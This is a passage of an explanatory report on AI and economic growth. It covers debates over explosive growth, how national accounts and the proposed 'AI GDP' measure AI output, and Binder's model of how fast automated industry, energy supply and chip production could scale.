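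The result depends on consumers' preferences. If the elasticity were above 1, consumers would shift their spending towards the cheaper goods, and total growth would rise towards 20 percent. The result also depends on people spending their income on consumption. GDP includes investment, so if owners used most of the machines to build more machines, cheap goods' share of GDP would fall more slowly.

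Binder accepts that human services will become relatively expensive and that people may prefer human babysitters and singers, but argues that this would not stop physical production from expanding, because an automated industrial sector would need no human labour and nothing from the rest of the economy. Even very expensive childcare, for example, would not slow an automated steel mill, because the mill would have no workers who need it.

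This seems right for physical output, but it doesn't answer Moll and Imas, whose argument is about GDP. Binder doesn't try to convert machines and tons into GDP, because full automation would drastically change the prices used for the conversion. Both sides could therefore be right, although their headline numbers would suggest very different economies.

Potlogea and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, dispute the sceptics' view of GDP. They argue that cost-disease effects are overrated, because growth in their GATE model takes off when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth usually still accelerates greatly when they make the model's bottlenecks much stronger than in its standard version.

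A rough calculation using GATE's elasticity of about 0.6 suggests that if machines took over 30 percent of tasks and did them without limit, output could rise to about 1.7 times its former level, or 2.5 times if the displaced workers all moved to other tasks. Growth would be 15 to 25 percent a year if this rise took four years, but 3 to 5 percent a year if it took twenty.

High growth at 30 percent automation therefore depends mostly on how quickly tasks are automated. The model is weakest here because it leaves out the delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it. The GATE results are good evidence that bottlenecks alone don't rule out a burst of rapid growth, but they can't show that one is likely by 2041.

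### How fast machines have taken over tasks

The economists Jones and Tonetti try to measure the speed of automation from history. They treat production as a fixed list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the past century, because official statistics do not record this. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

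They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation raises growth mainly by moving work from people to the faster-improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines' minimum advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their evidence that machines have driven most past growth is therefore much weaker than it looks from the precise percentages.

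Jones and Tonetti then project the model forward, automating research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and is nearly 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about their work, gives 13 percent growth in 2040 for their fastest scenario.

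The model also gives a rough rule for the pace of automation that any growth rate would require. As long as workers' share of income stays constant, output per person grows each year by about

0.5 + 1.43x percent

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. The 0.5 is the assumed yearly improvement in what people can do, and 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ) with an elasticity of 0.3.

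| Growth of output per person | Human tasks automated per year (x) | Share of today's human tasks automated in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 1.7% (historical pace) | 22% |
| 4.5% | 2.8% | 34% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 63% |
| 30% | 21% | 95% |

Under this rule, weak links alone do not rule out double-digit growth. Reaching it would require automating at about four times the historical pace for years and investing enough to build all the machines. Moll and Imas would presumably doubt that firms could manage this. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and says automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine; the rule shows how much earlier it would have to happen.

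### Why firms may be slow to use AI

A machine that can do a job adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it. In Shenk's example, AI reads medical scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it has to deal with device regulations, insurance codes, state licensing boards and the question of who pays if the software misses a tumour. Electrification took about forty years and computerisation twenty.

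Most companies are still experimenting with AI or running pilot projects, and about a third have begun to use it more widely, according to the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI very little or not at all.

Firms that use AI tend to be more productive, but comparing them with other firms can overstate AI's effect. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, describes an OECD study of firms in 15 economies. Large firms and those with skilled technical staff were more likely to adopt AI, and these existing advantages explained part of the productivity gap. Other firms might gain less from the same software.

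Binder expects faster adoption because AI that can do a whole job would be more like a newly arrived skilled worker than a new kind of machine. Firms already know how to give work to people, and they have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. Moll and Imas reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers. The comparison probably fits software best, since an AI system can join an existing team of programmers at once, while an automated mine needs new equipment.

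Binder argues that slow adoption can, in any case, only delay an industrial explosion. A few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI capable of all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But whether growth stays in single digits over the next fifteen years depends largely on how long the delay is. If such AI arrived in 2032 and took ten years to spread through industry, most of the rapid growth would come after 2041, and Moll and Imas would have been right about the period they discuss.

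### American growth and productivity in late 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. That rate is within Moll and Imas's baseline range, but it covers a single quarter, and quarterly growth fluctuates a lot. Some of the growth also reflects investment in AI, and building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its computers make anyone more productive.

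Output per hour worked is a better test of whether AI is raising productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it had grown 2.1 percent from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the second half of the year.

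These figures are evidence against the prediction that AI would have transformed the economy by now, but they don't yet support Moll and Imas's baseline either. With a slow-growing workforce, GDP growth of 4 to 5 percent would require output per hour to rise by about 4 percent a year, nearly twice the current rate.

The data are less informative about the 2030s. When Jones and Tonetti assume the historical pace of automation, a future that ends in explosive growth looks the same for 75 years as one in which growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent. Their computer-industry scenario is easier to check because it starts with growth of 4.2 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030. Several more years of growth near 2 percent would count strongly against it.

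Shenk suggests watching more specific signs, such as whether AI spreads to heavily regulated industries, whether pay gaps between occupations narrow, and whether scientists produce more per dollar of research. In May 2026, Shenk found no clear change in any of these and judged that the sceptics were "winning on points".

Near-term growth also depends on continued AI investment. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed in December expected growth to continue. Their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later, and they considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause. Even a technology that eventually raises growth a great deal could first cause a recession if investors lose patience.

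### What economists and forecasters expect

The largest survey on the question found lower expectations than Moll and Imas's. Economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters all expected AI in 2030 to be far more capable than at the time of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. But the economists expected GDP and productivity growth to stay close to past trends.

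The working paper on the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports a median forecast of 2.5 percent annual GDP growth in every group. Forecasts by government agencies and private firms are typically 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Employees of AI companies were one of the groups surveyed, so the double-digit forecasts that Moll and Imas quote may be common among prominent people in AI but not typical of AI company employees.

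The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed humans at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance. Even then, experts expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Disagreement about how capable AI will become therefore can't fully explain their low forecasts.

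One forecaster in the survey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave a 49 percent chance of rapid progress and predicted growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate, output would grow about 260-fold, compared with a doubling at 3.5 percent.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so the answers predate much of this year's progress in AI. A later survey by the same institute suggests that opinions have not changed much. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of each group thought the world would change little by the end of 2030. Other economists are optimistic but don't predict explosive growth. In an October Financial Times survey of 94 economists, described by 冷眸, 54 percent expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade.

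These opinions are hard to weigh. Economists have long experience of technologies that took decades to raise productivity, and 2.5 percent is a sensible forecast if AI resembles those technologies. But no forecaster has a record of predicting growth in an economy where machines can do most human work. Moll and Imas suspect that AI researchers mistake rapid change in their own workplaces for change in the whole economy. Economists could instead underestimate the change, since all their growth data come from economies that needed human workers.

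## Whose output is counted: human GDP, AI GDP and physical output

Most economists' growth forecasts are forecasts of GDP, while Binder's yearly doublings are of physical output, such as tons, machines and kilowatt-hours. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) propose a third measure, AI GDP, which treats the AI sector as a separate economy that trades with the human one. Their human GDP is essentially conventional GDP, covering final purchases by people and governments and investment by firms. They estimate that American AI GDP grew more than 2,500 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while ordinary GDP growth stayed moderate. Because forecasts use different measures, some disagreement about growth would remain even if everyone agreed on what machines will be able to do.

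### One economy with five growth rates

Suppose an economy produces human services worth 90 and machine-made goods worth 10. The output of services grows 2 percent a year, while the output of goods doubles every year. People keep spending 90 percent of their money on services, so the price of goods relative to services roughly halves each year.

To combine the two into one growth rate, statisticians have to choose prices. If they keep using first-year prices, total output rises from 100 to 111.8 in the first year, or 11.8 percent. But because the goods keep their original high price as they multiply, they soon make up most of the total. After five years they account for 320 out of 419, and in the sixth year total output grows 77 percent.

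Chain weighting updates the prices every year. The American version calculates each year's growth twice, once at the old prices and once at the new ones, and takes the geometric mean. In this economy the two rates are 11.8 and 7.3 percent, which gives 9.5 percent. If statisticians could update the prices continuously, growth would be 9.1 percent every year, because the spending shares don't change.

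| Measure | Growth in the sixth year | Output after six years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made goods | 100% | 64 |
| Whole economy at first-year prices | 77% | 7.4 |
| Whole economy, chain-weighted | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| Whole economy at sixth-year prices | 7.3% | 1.25 |
| Human services | 2% | 1.13 |

All five rows describe the same economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted chain weighting in 1996, after rapidly falling computer prices had made its growth figures depend heavily on the choice of base year. Chain weighting is a compromise between first-year prices, which overstate the value of goods that have since become plentiful, and last-year prices, which understate what those goods were worth when they were scarce.

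Chain-weighted growth depends mostly on the share of spending that goes to fast-growing goods, which is why cost disease slows it. If the share spent on machine-made goods instead rose to half, growth would be 43 percent.

Investment could cause such a shift if owners spent most of their income on machines that build more machines. In the extreme case that Binder calculates, output of every good grows at the same rate, so the measured growth rate is the same whichever prices are used. GDP would therefore fail to reflect an industrial explosion only if most spending still went to goods and services whose output grows slowly.

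Chained figures are less reliable over long periods. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies of China and the United States* (2017) explains that a chained index may not return to its starting value even if all prices and quantities do. Two economies could start and end with identical goods and still have different measured growth. This matters little when growth is slow, but it makes chained GDP a poor measure of how much an economy has grown after decades in which some outputs grew very fast and others did not.

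### How national accounts treat AI

AI companies mostly sell services to other firms, and statisticians do not add those sales to GDP on top of what the buyers produce. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Economy*, Bureau of Economic Analysis economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) describe a software company that pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and sells the finished program for $100. GDP rises by $100, not $125, because the AI service is an intermediate input, like the steel in a car, and the program's price already covers its cost.

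Although economists say that such inputs "net out", the AI company still contributes $25 to GDP, and the software company contributes the other $75. Final spending shows only the $100 program. If the code generator also made the programmers more productive, that gain would be part of the software company's profits, and Highfill and colleagues note that statisticians could not separate it out.

GDP statistics are more likely to miss improvements in AI than firms' spending on it. Suppose next year's code generator is ten times as capable and still costs $25. If the software company sells the same program for $100, GDP doesn't change. Real GDP rises only if the company writes more programs or better ones, and better programs count only if statisticians detect the improvement.

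Other AI spending enters GDP directly. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption. If a telecommunications company pays $100 for customer-service software that uses AI, the purchase counts as investment. The same is true if it spends $50 on research and $50 on building the software itself. Research that goes into training a new AI model also counts as investment under international rules adopted in 2008.

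Software and films that a firm makes for its own use have no market price, so statisticians often value them at what they cost to make. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, warn that this method becomes unreliable when AI can produce them for almost nothing. If AI cut the cost of the telecommunications company's $50 program to $5, the accounts would record a 90 percent fall in investment, even though the company had the same program. Real investment would stay level only if statisticians also recorded a 90 percent fall in the program's price.

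Data centres count as investment too, but most of their contents are imported. If an American firm buys a $100,000 server built in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000. Statisticians subtract imports, so American GDP does not change. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. They find that this boom added much less to GDP than to spending, because factories in Asia make most of the chips and much of the equipment. Once the servers are running, the computing services sold from them do add to American output. Carpinelli and colleagues expect that contribution to become about as large as that of the investment.

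All this is hard to follow in official statistics because AI has no category of its own. In the American tables, every category that includes AI also includes other things, even though the tables are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules lists AI as a distinct type of software. Highfill and colleagues discuss adding a satellite account for AI, which is a supplementary set of statistics that brings together data on one theme from across the economy without changing GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis already has one for the marine economy, which made up 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2022.

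### The AI economy as an island

Korinek and McKelvey ask readers to imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island. The island brings in human workers, electricity and equipment, and exports AI services. Economists could calculate its GDP as they would for any country, by adding up its final products and subtracting its imports.

Nobody publishes figures for AI GDP, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate it from electricity use. They start with projections of how much power American AI data centres use, calculate how many hours of chip time that power supports, and multiply by the hourly rental price of each type of chip. This gives spending on computing of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The amount of computing grew by about 213 percent a year, faster than spending, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Worldwide figures based on chip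 sales show even faster growth in spending.

Korinek and McKelvey next split the computing in half. One half goes to training and research, which produces better models. This is the island's investment, and they call the result "model capital". The other half goes to inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. Most of this is exported, and the rest runs the AI tools that AI researchers use themselves. To estimate the revenue of AI services, they multiply the cost of inference computing by 1.5, which allows for the value of the models and the software around them.

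| Item in 2025 | Billions of dollars | Role in the island's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 110 | Investment |
| Revenue from AI services | 164 | Exports |
| Electricity | −12 | Import |
| Staff who build and run AI services | −11 | Import |
| Data-centre staff | −0.4 | Import |
| AI GDP | 251 | |

Chips and data centres do not appear in the table because the island imports them and installs them as investment. The import and investment entries cancel, as they do for the server from Taiwan.

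An AI GDP of $251 billion is a little under 1 percent of American GDP and similar to the revenue of the country's airlines. It is roughly what AI already contributes to American GDP, so adding the two would count most of it twice.

Korinek and McKelvey assume, based on anecdotal evidence, that computing is split equally between training and inference, but the total does not depend much on this assumption. If 70 percent of the computing went to training, AI GDP would be about $233 billion.

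The treatment of chips matters more. After subtracting power and data-centre staff, about four-fifths of AI GDP is the rental value of chips and buildings that the human economy supplied. GDP normally ignores the wearing out of equipment, a modest omission for most countries. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, so the island's output after replacing them would be much smaller than $251 billion. Humans also own everything on the island and receive its profits, so AI GDP measures what AI systems produce rather than what they earn.

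### Where the 2,600 percent comes from

In current dollars, AI GDP grew about 145 percent a year. The far higher figure comes from adjusting for quality. If a dollar buys sixteen times as much AI this year as last year, it counts as sixteen times as much output.

To measure this, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. They group the models by their scores on standard tests and track the price of the cheapest model in each group every month. AI companies charge by the token, which is roughly a fragment of a word. At a given level of performance, the price per token falls about 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens as it did a year earlier. But answers also get about 2.2 times as long each year. After adjusting for length, the price of an answer falls about 94 percent a year, so a dollar buys about sixteen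 times as many answers.

Spending on inference rises 2.4-fold a year, which multiplied by 16 gives growth of about 39-fold. Training compute triples each year and better methods make each unit almost three times as effective, which gives roughly ninefold growth. The average of the two is 24-fold growth in AI production, or about 2,300 percent a year. AI GDP grows somewhat faster, at about 2,600 percent, because the island's imports of electricity and labour grow more slowly than its output.

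At these rates, Korinek and McKelvey's index puts AI GDP in 2025 at $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, more than the whole American economy produced in 2024. Nobody would have paid that much for the AI output. Chain weighting prevents such a result in the example with human services, but not here, because the island produces almost nothing that improves slowly.

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) objects that adjusting for quality describes what sellers produce, not how much buyers value it. Extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point and much less after that. A firm that uses AI to draft 100 letters a day would not be 39 times better off with 3,900. Korinek and McKelvey similarly acknowledge that test scores may not reflect usefulness at work, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

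The index could also leave out real gains. It adds each new group of top models only in the month after their release, so it never counts the benefit of being able to do something for the first time. It also measures chips by their calculating speed, which ignores improvements in memory. Both omissions seem minor compared with the assumption that sixteen times as many answers are worth sixteen times as much.

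If all the measured improvement had passed directly into final goods, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey offer this as an upper bound and do not claim that official growth figures are already seriously wrong. They compare the AI sector to a country that exports far more each year but gets a much lower price for each unit, a pattern similar to that of semiconductors for decades.

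### People and machines in the same accounts

AI GDP develops an idea from an earlier paper, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018). Economists usually say that people consume and supply labour, while machines receive investment and supply capital services. The paper instead describes both as absorbing resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and as supplying work. In this framework, a person's food and a server's electricity have the same economic role, and whether to call such spending consumption or investment depends on whose point of view one takes.

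In the simplest version, everything the economy produces goes to one group or the other:

human absorption + machine absorption = total output

Each group's size changes from one period to the next according to

N′ = G(x) × N

where N is the present number of people or machines, x is what each one absorbs, and G shows how far that lets the group grow. At G = 1, the group only replaces itself. At G = 2, it doubles. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, stresses that machines need not be conscious to absorb resources, and concludes that an economy of machines producing only for machines is possible. Human buyers are therefore not a logical requirement for growth, although this doesn't show that the people who own the machines would want such an economy. The framework also raises the question of whether people and machines would compete for land and energy.

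Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applied the idea to US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018. Consumption, or human absorption, was 68 percent of GDP. Investment, or machine absorption, was 18 percent, and government spending, which he counted as shared, was 17 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the country imported more than it exported.

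The split is very rough. Investment includes new homes, which people live in, so 18 percent is too high in that respect. Korinek points to a larger error in the other direction, which is that the 18 percent leaves out most of what AI systems absorb, such as the electricity for a data centre, because it counts as an intermediate input.

Real growth also depends on which basket of goods is used to adjust for inflation. The goods machines use have become cheaper much faster than the goods people buy, so the same increase in spending counts as more real growth when measured with the machines' basket. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's estimate that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human economy almost stagnated. The article does not explain the calculation, and "almost stagnated" is a harsh description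 of a decade in which American GDP grew around 2 percent a year.

The earlier symmetric accounts treat new chips as the machines' subsistence, so buying more of them raises machine absorption at once. In AI GDP, the purchase cancels out, and the chips affect the total only once they start working. The symmetric accounts are better for measuring who gets the economy's resources, and AI GDP is better for measuring how much AI produces.

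### Counting what gets built

Binder avoids GDP partly because an industrial explosion would upend prices. He also thinks physical output is closer to what people should care about, since military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on its price in dollars.

Binder's data are still in dollars, because tracking millions of products in physical units would be unrealistic. With production methods held fixed, a given dollar amount at 2017 prices represents a fixed quantity of steel or electricity. His approach therefore doesn't need a quality adjustment, the weakest part of AI GDP.

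Total physical output is hard to measure because steel, robots and electricity have no common unit. This matters until everything grows at the same rate, when a doubling of output means twice as much of each thing. Before then, if robot production rose tenfold while electricity supply rose by half, measuring the growth in physical output would require deciding how many kilowatt-hours a robot is worth. Improving technology would cause the same problem, because a new robot might do the work of three old ones.

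Quantities can also miss changes in how people produce things. Coyle and Poquiz point out that tables of inputs and outputs during the Industrial Revolution would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory system. Seeing that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers.

### Which measure to use

The best available measure of living standards is consumption per person, adjusted for prices by chain weighting. Total GDP can mislead because it includes investment. If all the machine-made goods in the earlier example were machines for making more machines, GDP would grow 9.5 percent a year while people's consumption of services grew 2 percent. Korinek and McKelvey accept that conventional GDP reflects how fast human welfare has improved so far, and that AI has affected it only modestly.

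The official figures leave out some benefits of AI. OpenAI had about 15.5 million paying subscribers in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so more than nine in ten used its chatbot without paying. Coyle and Poquiz explain that the accounts record no household consumption for these free users. AI GDP partly avoids this gap because its estimates start from the computing that AI companies use rather than what customers pay. New products are also hard to account for because they have no earlier price to compare with. The economist Jerry Hausman found that American statisticians had overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones.

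In the past, errors of this kind have been too small to change the overall picture. Korinek and McKelvey cite two studies that found unmeasured digital services could not explain the slowdown in productivity growth since the mid-2000s. They think AI could be different because it could replace people, whereas better chips and free websites were useful only as far as people had time and attention to use them. This argument is reasonable for the future, but today's free chatbots are much more like free websites than replacement workers.

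*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) criticizes GDP more broadly, because it doesn't measure who receives the gains and can rise while a country runs down its natural resources or its institutions. The paper proposes judging growth by whether it expands what people are able to do, while keeping GDP for purposes such as measuring how much a government could tax. That seems sensible, though abilities and institutions are far harder to measure than sales.

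Governments collect taxes in current dollars, so quality-adjusted growth is of little use for planning them. A 10 percent tax on all of AI GDP would have raised about $25 billion in 2025, however much the models had improved. Korinek and McKelvey argue that finance ministries need such estimates because AI could shrink the wages that most tax revenue depends on, and because nobody currently knows how much a tax on computing would raise. AI GDP would help ministries estimate the revenue from a computing tax, but they would need to track wages directly, since AI revenue could grow quickly whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive.

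Military planners need to know specific physical quantities. A country's GDP might barely change if the price of drones fell as fast as its production of them rose, even though the extra drones would matter to its neighbours. A single total for physical output is not much better, because steel capacity is a poor guide to whether a country can make guidance chips.

The main reason to measure the AI economy separately is early warning. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a shorter paper on the same estimates, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urge statistical agencies to start building AI accounts now. They worry that central banks could be caught off guard if AI became a close substitute for workers. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with wages instead of with the price of last year's models, and the price might stop falling so fast. If AI companies' capacity to serve customers kept growing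 39-fold a year, their revenue would grow about twentyfold a year even if the price halved annually.

The quality-adjusted figure would be a poor warning sign, because it was already above 2,000 percent in 2024 and 2025 while productivity barely moved. A better sign would be growth in spending on AI accelerating towards that figure, which would suggest that customers had found valuable uses for the extra output. Coyle and Poquiz also recommend tracking electricity use, since countries already measure it well and it needs no adjustment for quality. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the American AI sector's power bill rose from $2.3 billion in 2023 to $11.9 billion in 2025. Electricity use would understate AI's growth as chips became more efficient, but it would show how much of the physical economy AI was starting to absorb.

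## How fast today's economy could change over, and whether output would be reinvested

The American economy could not start doubling every year as soon as machines could do all its work. Machinery makes up only about 1 percent of its output, and much of its capital is homes, shops, offices and hospitals. Industry would first have to shift towards machinery, metals and construction. The owners of the new factories would also have to keep reinvesting most of what the factories produced.

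Binder starts with a simplified case. Every year, investors put a fixed share of GDP, f, into a fully automated sector that also reinvests everything it produces. If that sector grows at the von Neumann rate g and needs v units of capital per unit of yearly output, it becomes as large as the whole existing economy after

T = ln(1 + gv/f) / g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. About 13 percent of American GDP now goes into structures, equipment and housing. With f at that level, g at 0.6 and v at 3, the new sector catches up in four and a half years. If investors committed only a thousandth of GDP, it would take twelve and a half. These results are close to Binder's own figures of about five and twelve years.

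The amount of seed money matters little, because the sector soon funds its own expansion. The growth rate, g, matters more. If it were 0.3, the same two cases would take about 7 and 23 years. But the formula assumes investors can turn every dollar into exactly the machines they need, and today's economy doesn't make enough of them.

### Building the industries that build machines

For a more realistic estimate, Binder divides the economy into 71 industries and uses a computer program to find the fastest route to the maximum-growth mix. At each moment, the program sets how much of its capacity each industry uses and where new capital goes. No industry can produce more than its installed plant allows. Expansion can use only the output left after industries have bought materials, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers. Consumption and net exports stay at today's level.

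The earlier example of steel and machines shows why the fastest route begins with machinery. Suppose that 240 of the economy's 300 machines make steel, a mix that limits growth to 30 percent a year, and that nobody can convert them to building machines. If every new machine goes to the machine shops, the number of machines there nearly doubles within about four months. The economy then has the right mix and can grow at 57 percent a year.

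The same strategy works for almost any distant goal. A planner who ultimately wanted more shoes would still do best to expand machinery first and switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway, because on a long journey it is worth making a detour to reach a fast road.

In the full model, output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because the country now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, take longest because power stations need a lot of capital and because energy is already a large part of the economy.

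### How long energy supply would take to double

Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single guide to the size of the economy, since all production needs energy.

| Output of utilities | Free labour, current plant hours | With robots and computing, current hours | With robots and computing, emergency hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
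| Eight times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Later doublings are quicker because the mix of industries is by then close to ideal. These figures assume that new plants open immediately and that people consume no more than they do today. The next table relaxes both assumptions for the case of emergency hours. The savings rate in that table is an upper limit, because the program invests less whenever consumption would otherwise fall below today's level.

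| Savings rate | Delay before new plants open | Time until utilities double | Time until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

With a savings rate of 50 percent and a six-month delay, energy supply doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Saving more than about 70 percent doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

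Binder's main estimate is that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. With realistic delays in opening new plants, this pace requires plants to run emergency hours. At current hours, the first doubling would take more than four years even if new plants opened instantly. Binder gives no figure for current hours with delays, but if a six-month delay added as much time as it does at emergency hours, the first doubling would take about six years.

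The savings rates in this model are far above today's. If consumption stays fixed, investment passes 60 percent of output by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. Consumption is now about four-fifths of output, so when its share has fallen to two-fifths, total output at constant prices must have doubled while households consume no more than before. Consumption can't rise immediately in the model, because several industries already sell all their spare output to consumers. But even if consumption grows fairly fast after the first year, energy supply doubles in about 3.2 years instead of 2.4.

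Tearing down unneeded buildings would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people still use most of them, and a house contains little that a machine shop could use.

The program also has advantages over any real economy, because it treats automation as certain to work from the first day and never puts a factory in the wrong place. Real investors would take time to be convinced, and builders would still be learning to work with robots. But the economy would probably have moved some way towards automation before the process began. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over cognitive work before physical work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Binder leaves out both the delays and this head start.

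Binder expects the boom to raise the prices of physical goods at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The boom might also draw more people into factories for a while. Higher prices would hurt many households before goods became cheap, which makes it less certain that governments would let the shift go ahead at full speed.

Robot numbers in the model rise from almost none to about 20 million around the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth at emergency hours. Binder compares this with Epoch AI's study of robot suppliers, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. But it also found that established kinds of robots have typically doubled every 10 to 16 months. Even if they doubled every ten months, 100,000 humanoids would become fewer than 3 million after four years, so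 reaching the model's 20 million would require considerably faster growth. Binder thinks this is achievable because robots would be a small part of the capital stock, and energy and raw materials would be harder to expand.

### Whether advanced chips would hold everything back

A model with 71 industries can easily miss a shortage of one specialised product. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since both robots and automated offices need them. According to Epoch AI, a single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

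An engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States argues in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that, over the next two to three years, even AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in advanced chip production only from 14 percent a year to about 17 to 18 percent. ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a year, at around $300 million each, and assembling and installing one takes seven to nine months. A new chip plant takes two to four years to build. Its engineers then send wafers through thousands of steps, work out why some chips failed, adjust the process and try again. Each run can take months, however quickly AI analyses the results. Robots would add little, because these plants already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs.

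Binder, writing online as djbinder, responds to similar doubts by arguing that chips are only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even if they are expensive. The industry could also make up for long delays by building more plants at once. If demand doubles every year and a plant takes three years to build, firms need seven plants under construction for every one in operation. All seven need lithography machines, so ASML and its suppliers would have to expand first. Binder's reply applies most clearly to an economy already organised for fast growth. He is also sceptical that chips would limit the change-over, but says he hasn't investigated this in detail.

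The disagreement depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. The five largest AI chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. On Binder's central estimate, one chip could replace about 16 workers. If every chip shipped were that powerful, together they could replace about 325 million people, nearly twice the American workforce. If the work needed a thousand times as much computing, they could replace only about 325,000. Binder accepts that needing so much computing could slow growth considerably for a while.

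So far, AI computing has grown much faster than chip-making capacity. Trammell and Korinek's figures show the stock of AI chips doubling about every ten months, helped by better designs and by a growing share of production going to AI. The research firm Enverus forecasts that yearly production of AI chips, measured by the power they use, will rise from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 (EnergyNow, 2026). That is about 54 percent growth a year. AI used 20 to 25 percent of the world's EUV capacity in 2025, so manufacturers could in principle make several times as many AI chips by no longer making chips for phones and laptops, but they could make this switch only once.

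Other parts of the supply chain have less slack. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. Memory and packaging therefore seem to have been the main limits on AI chip production that year.

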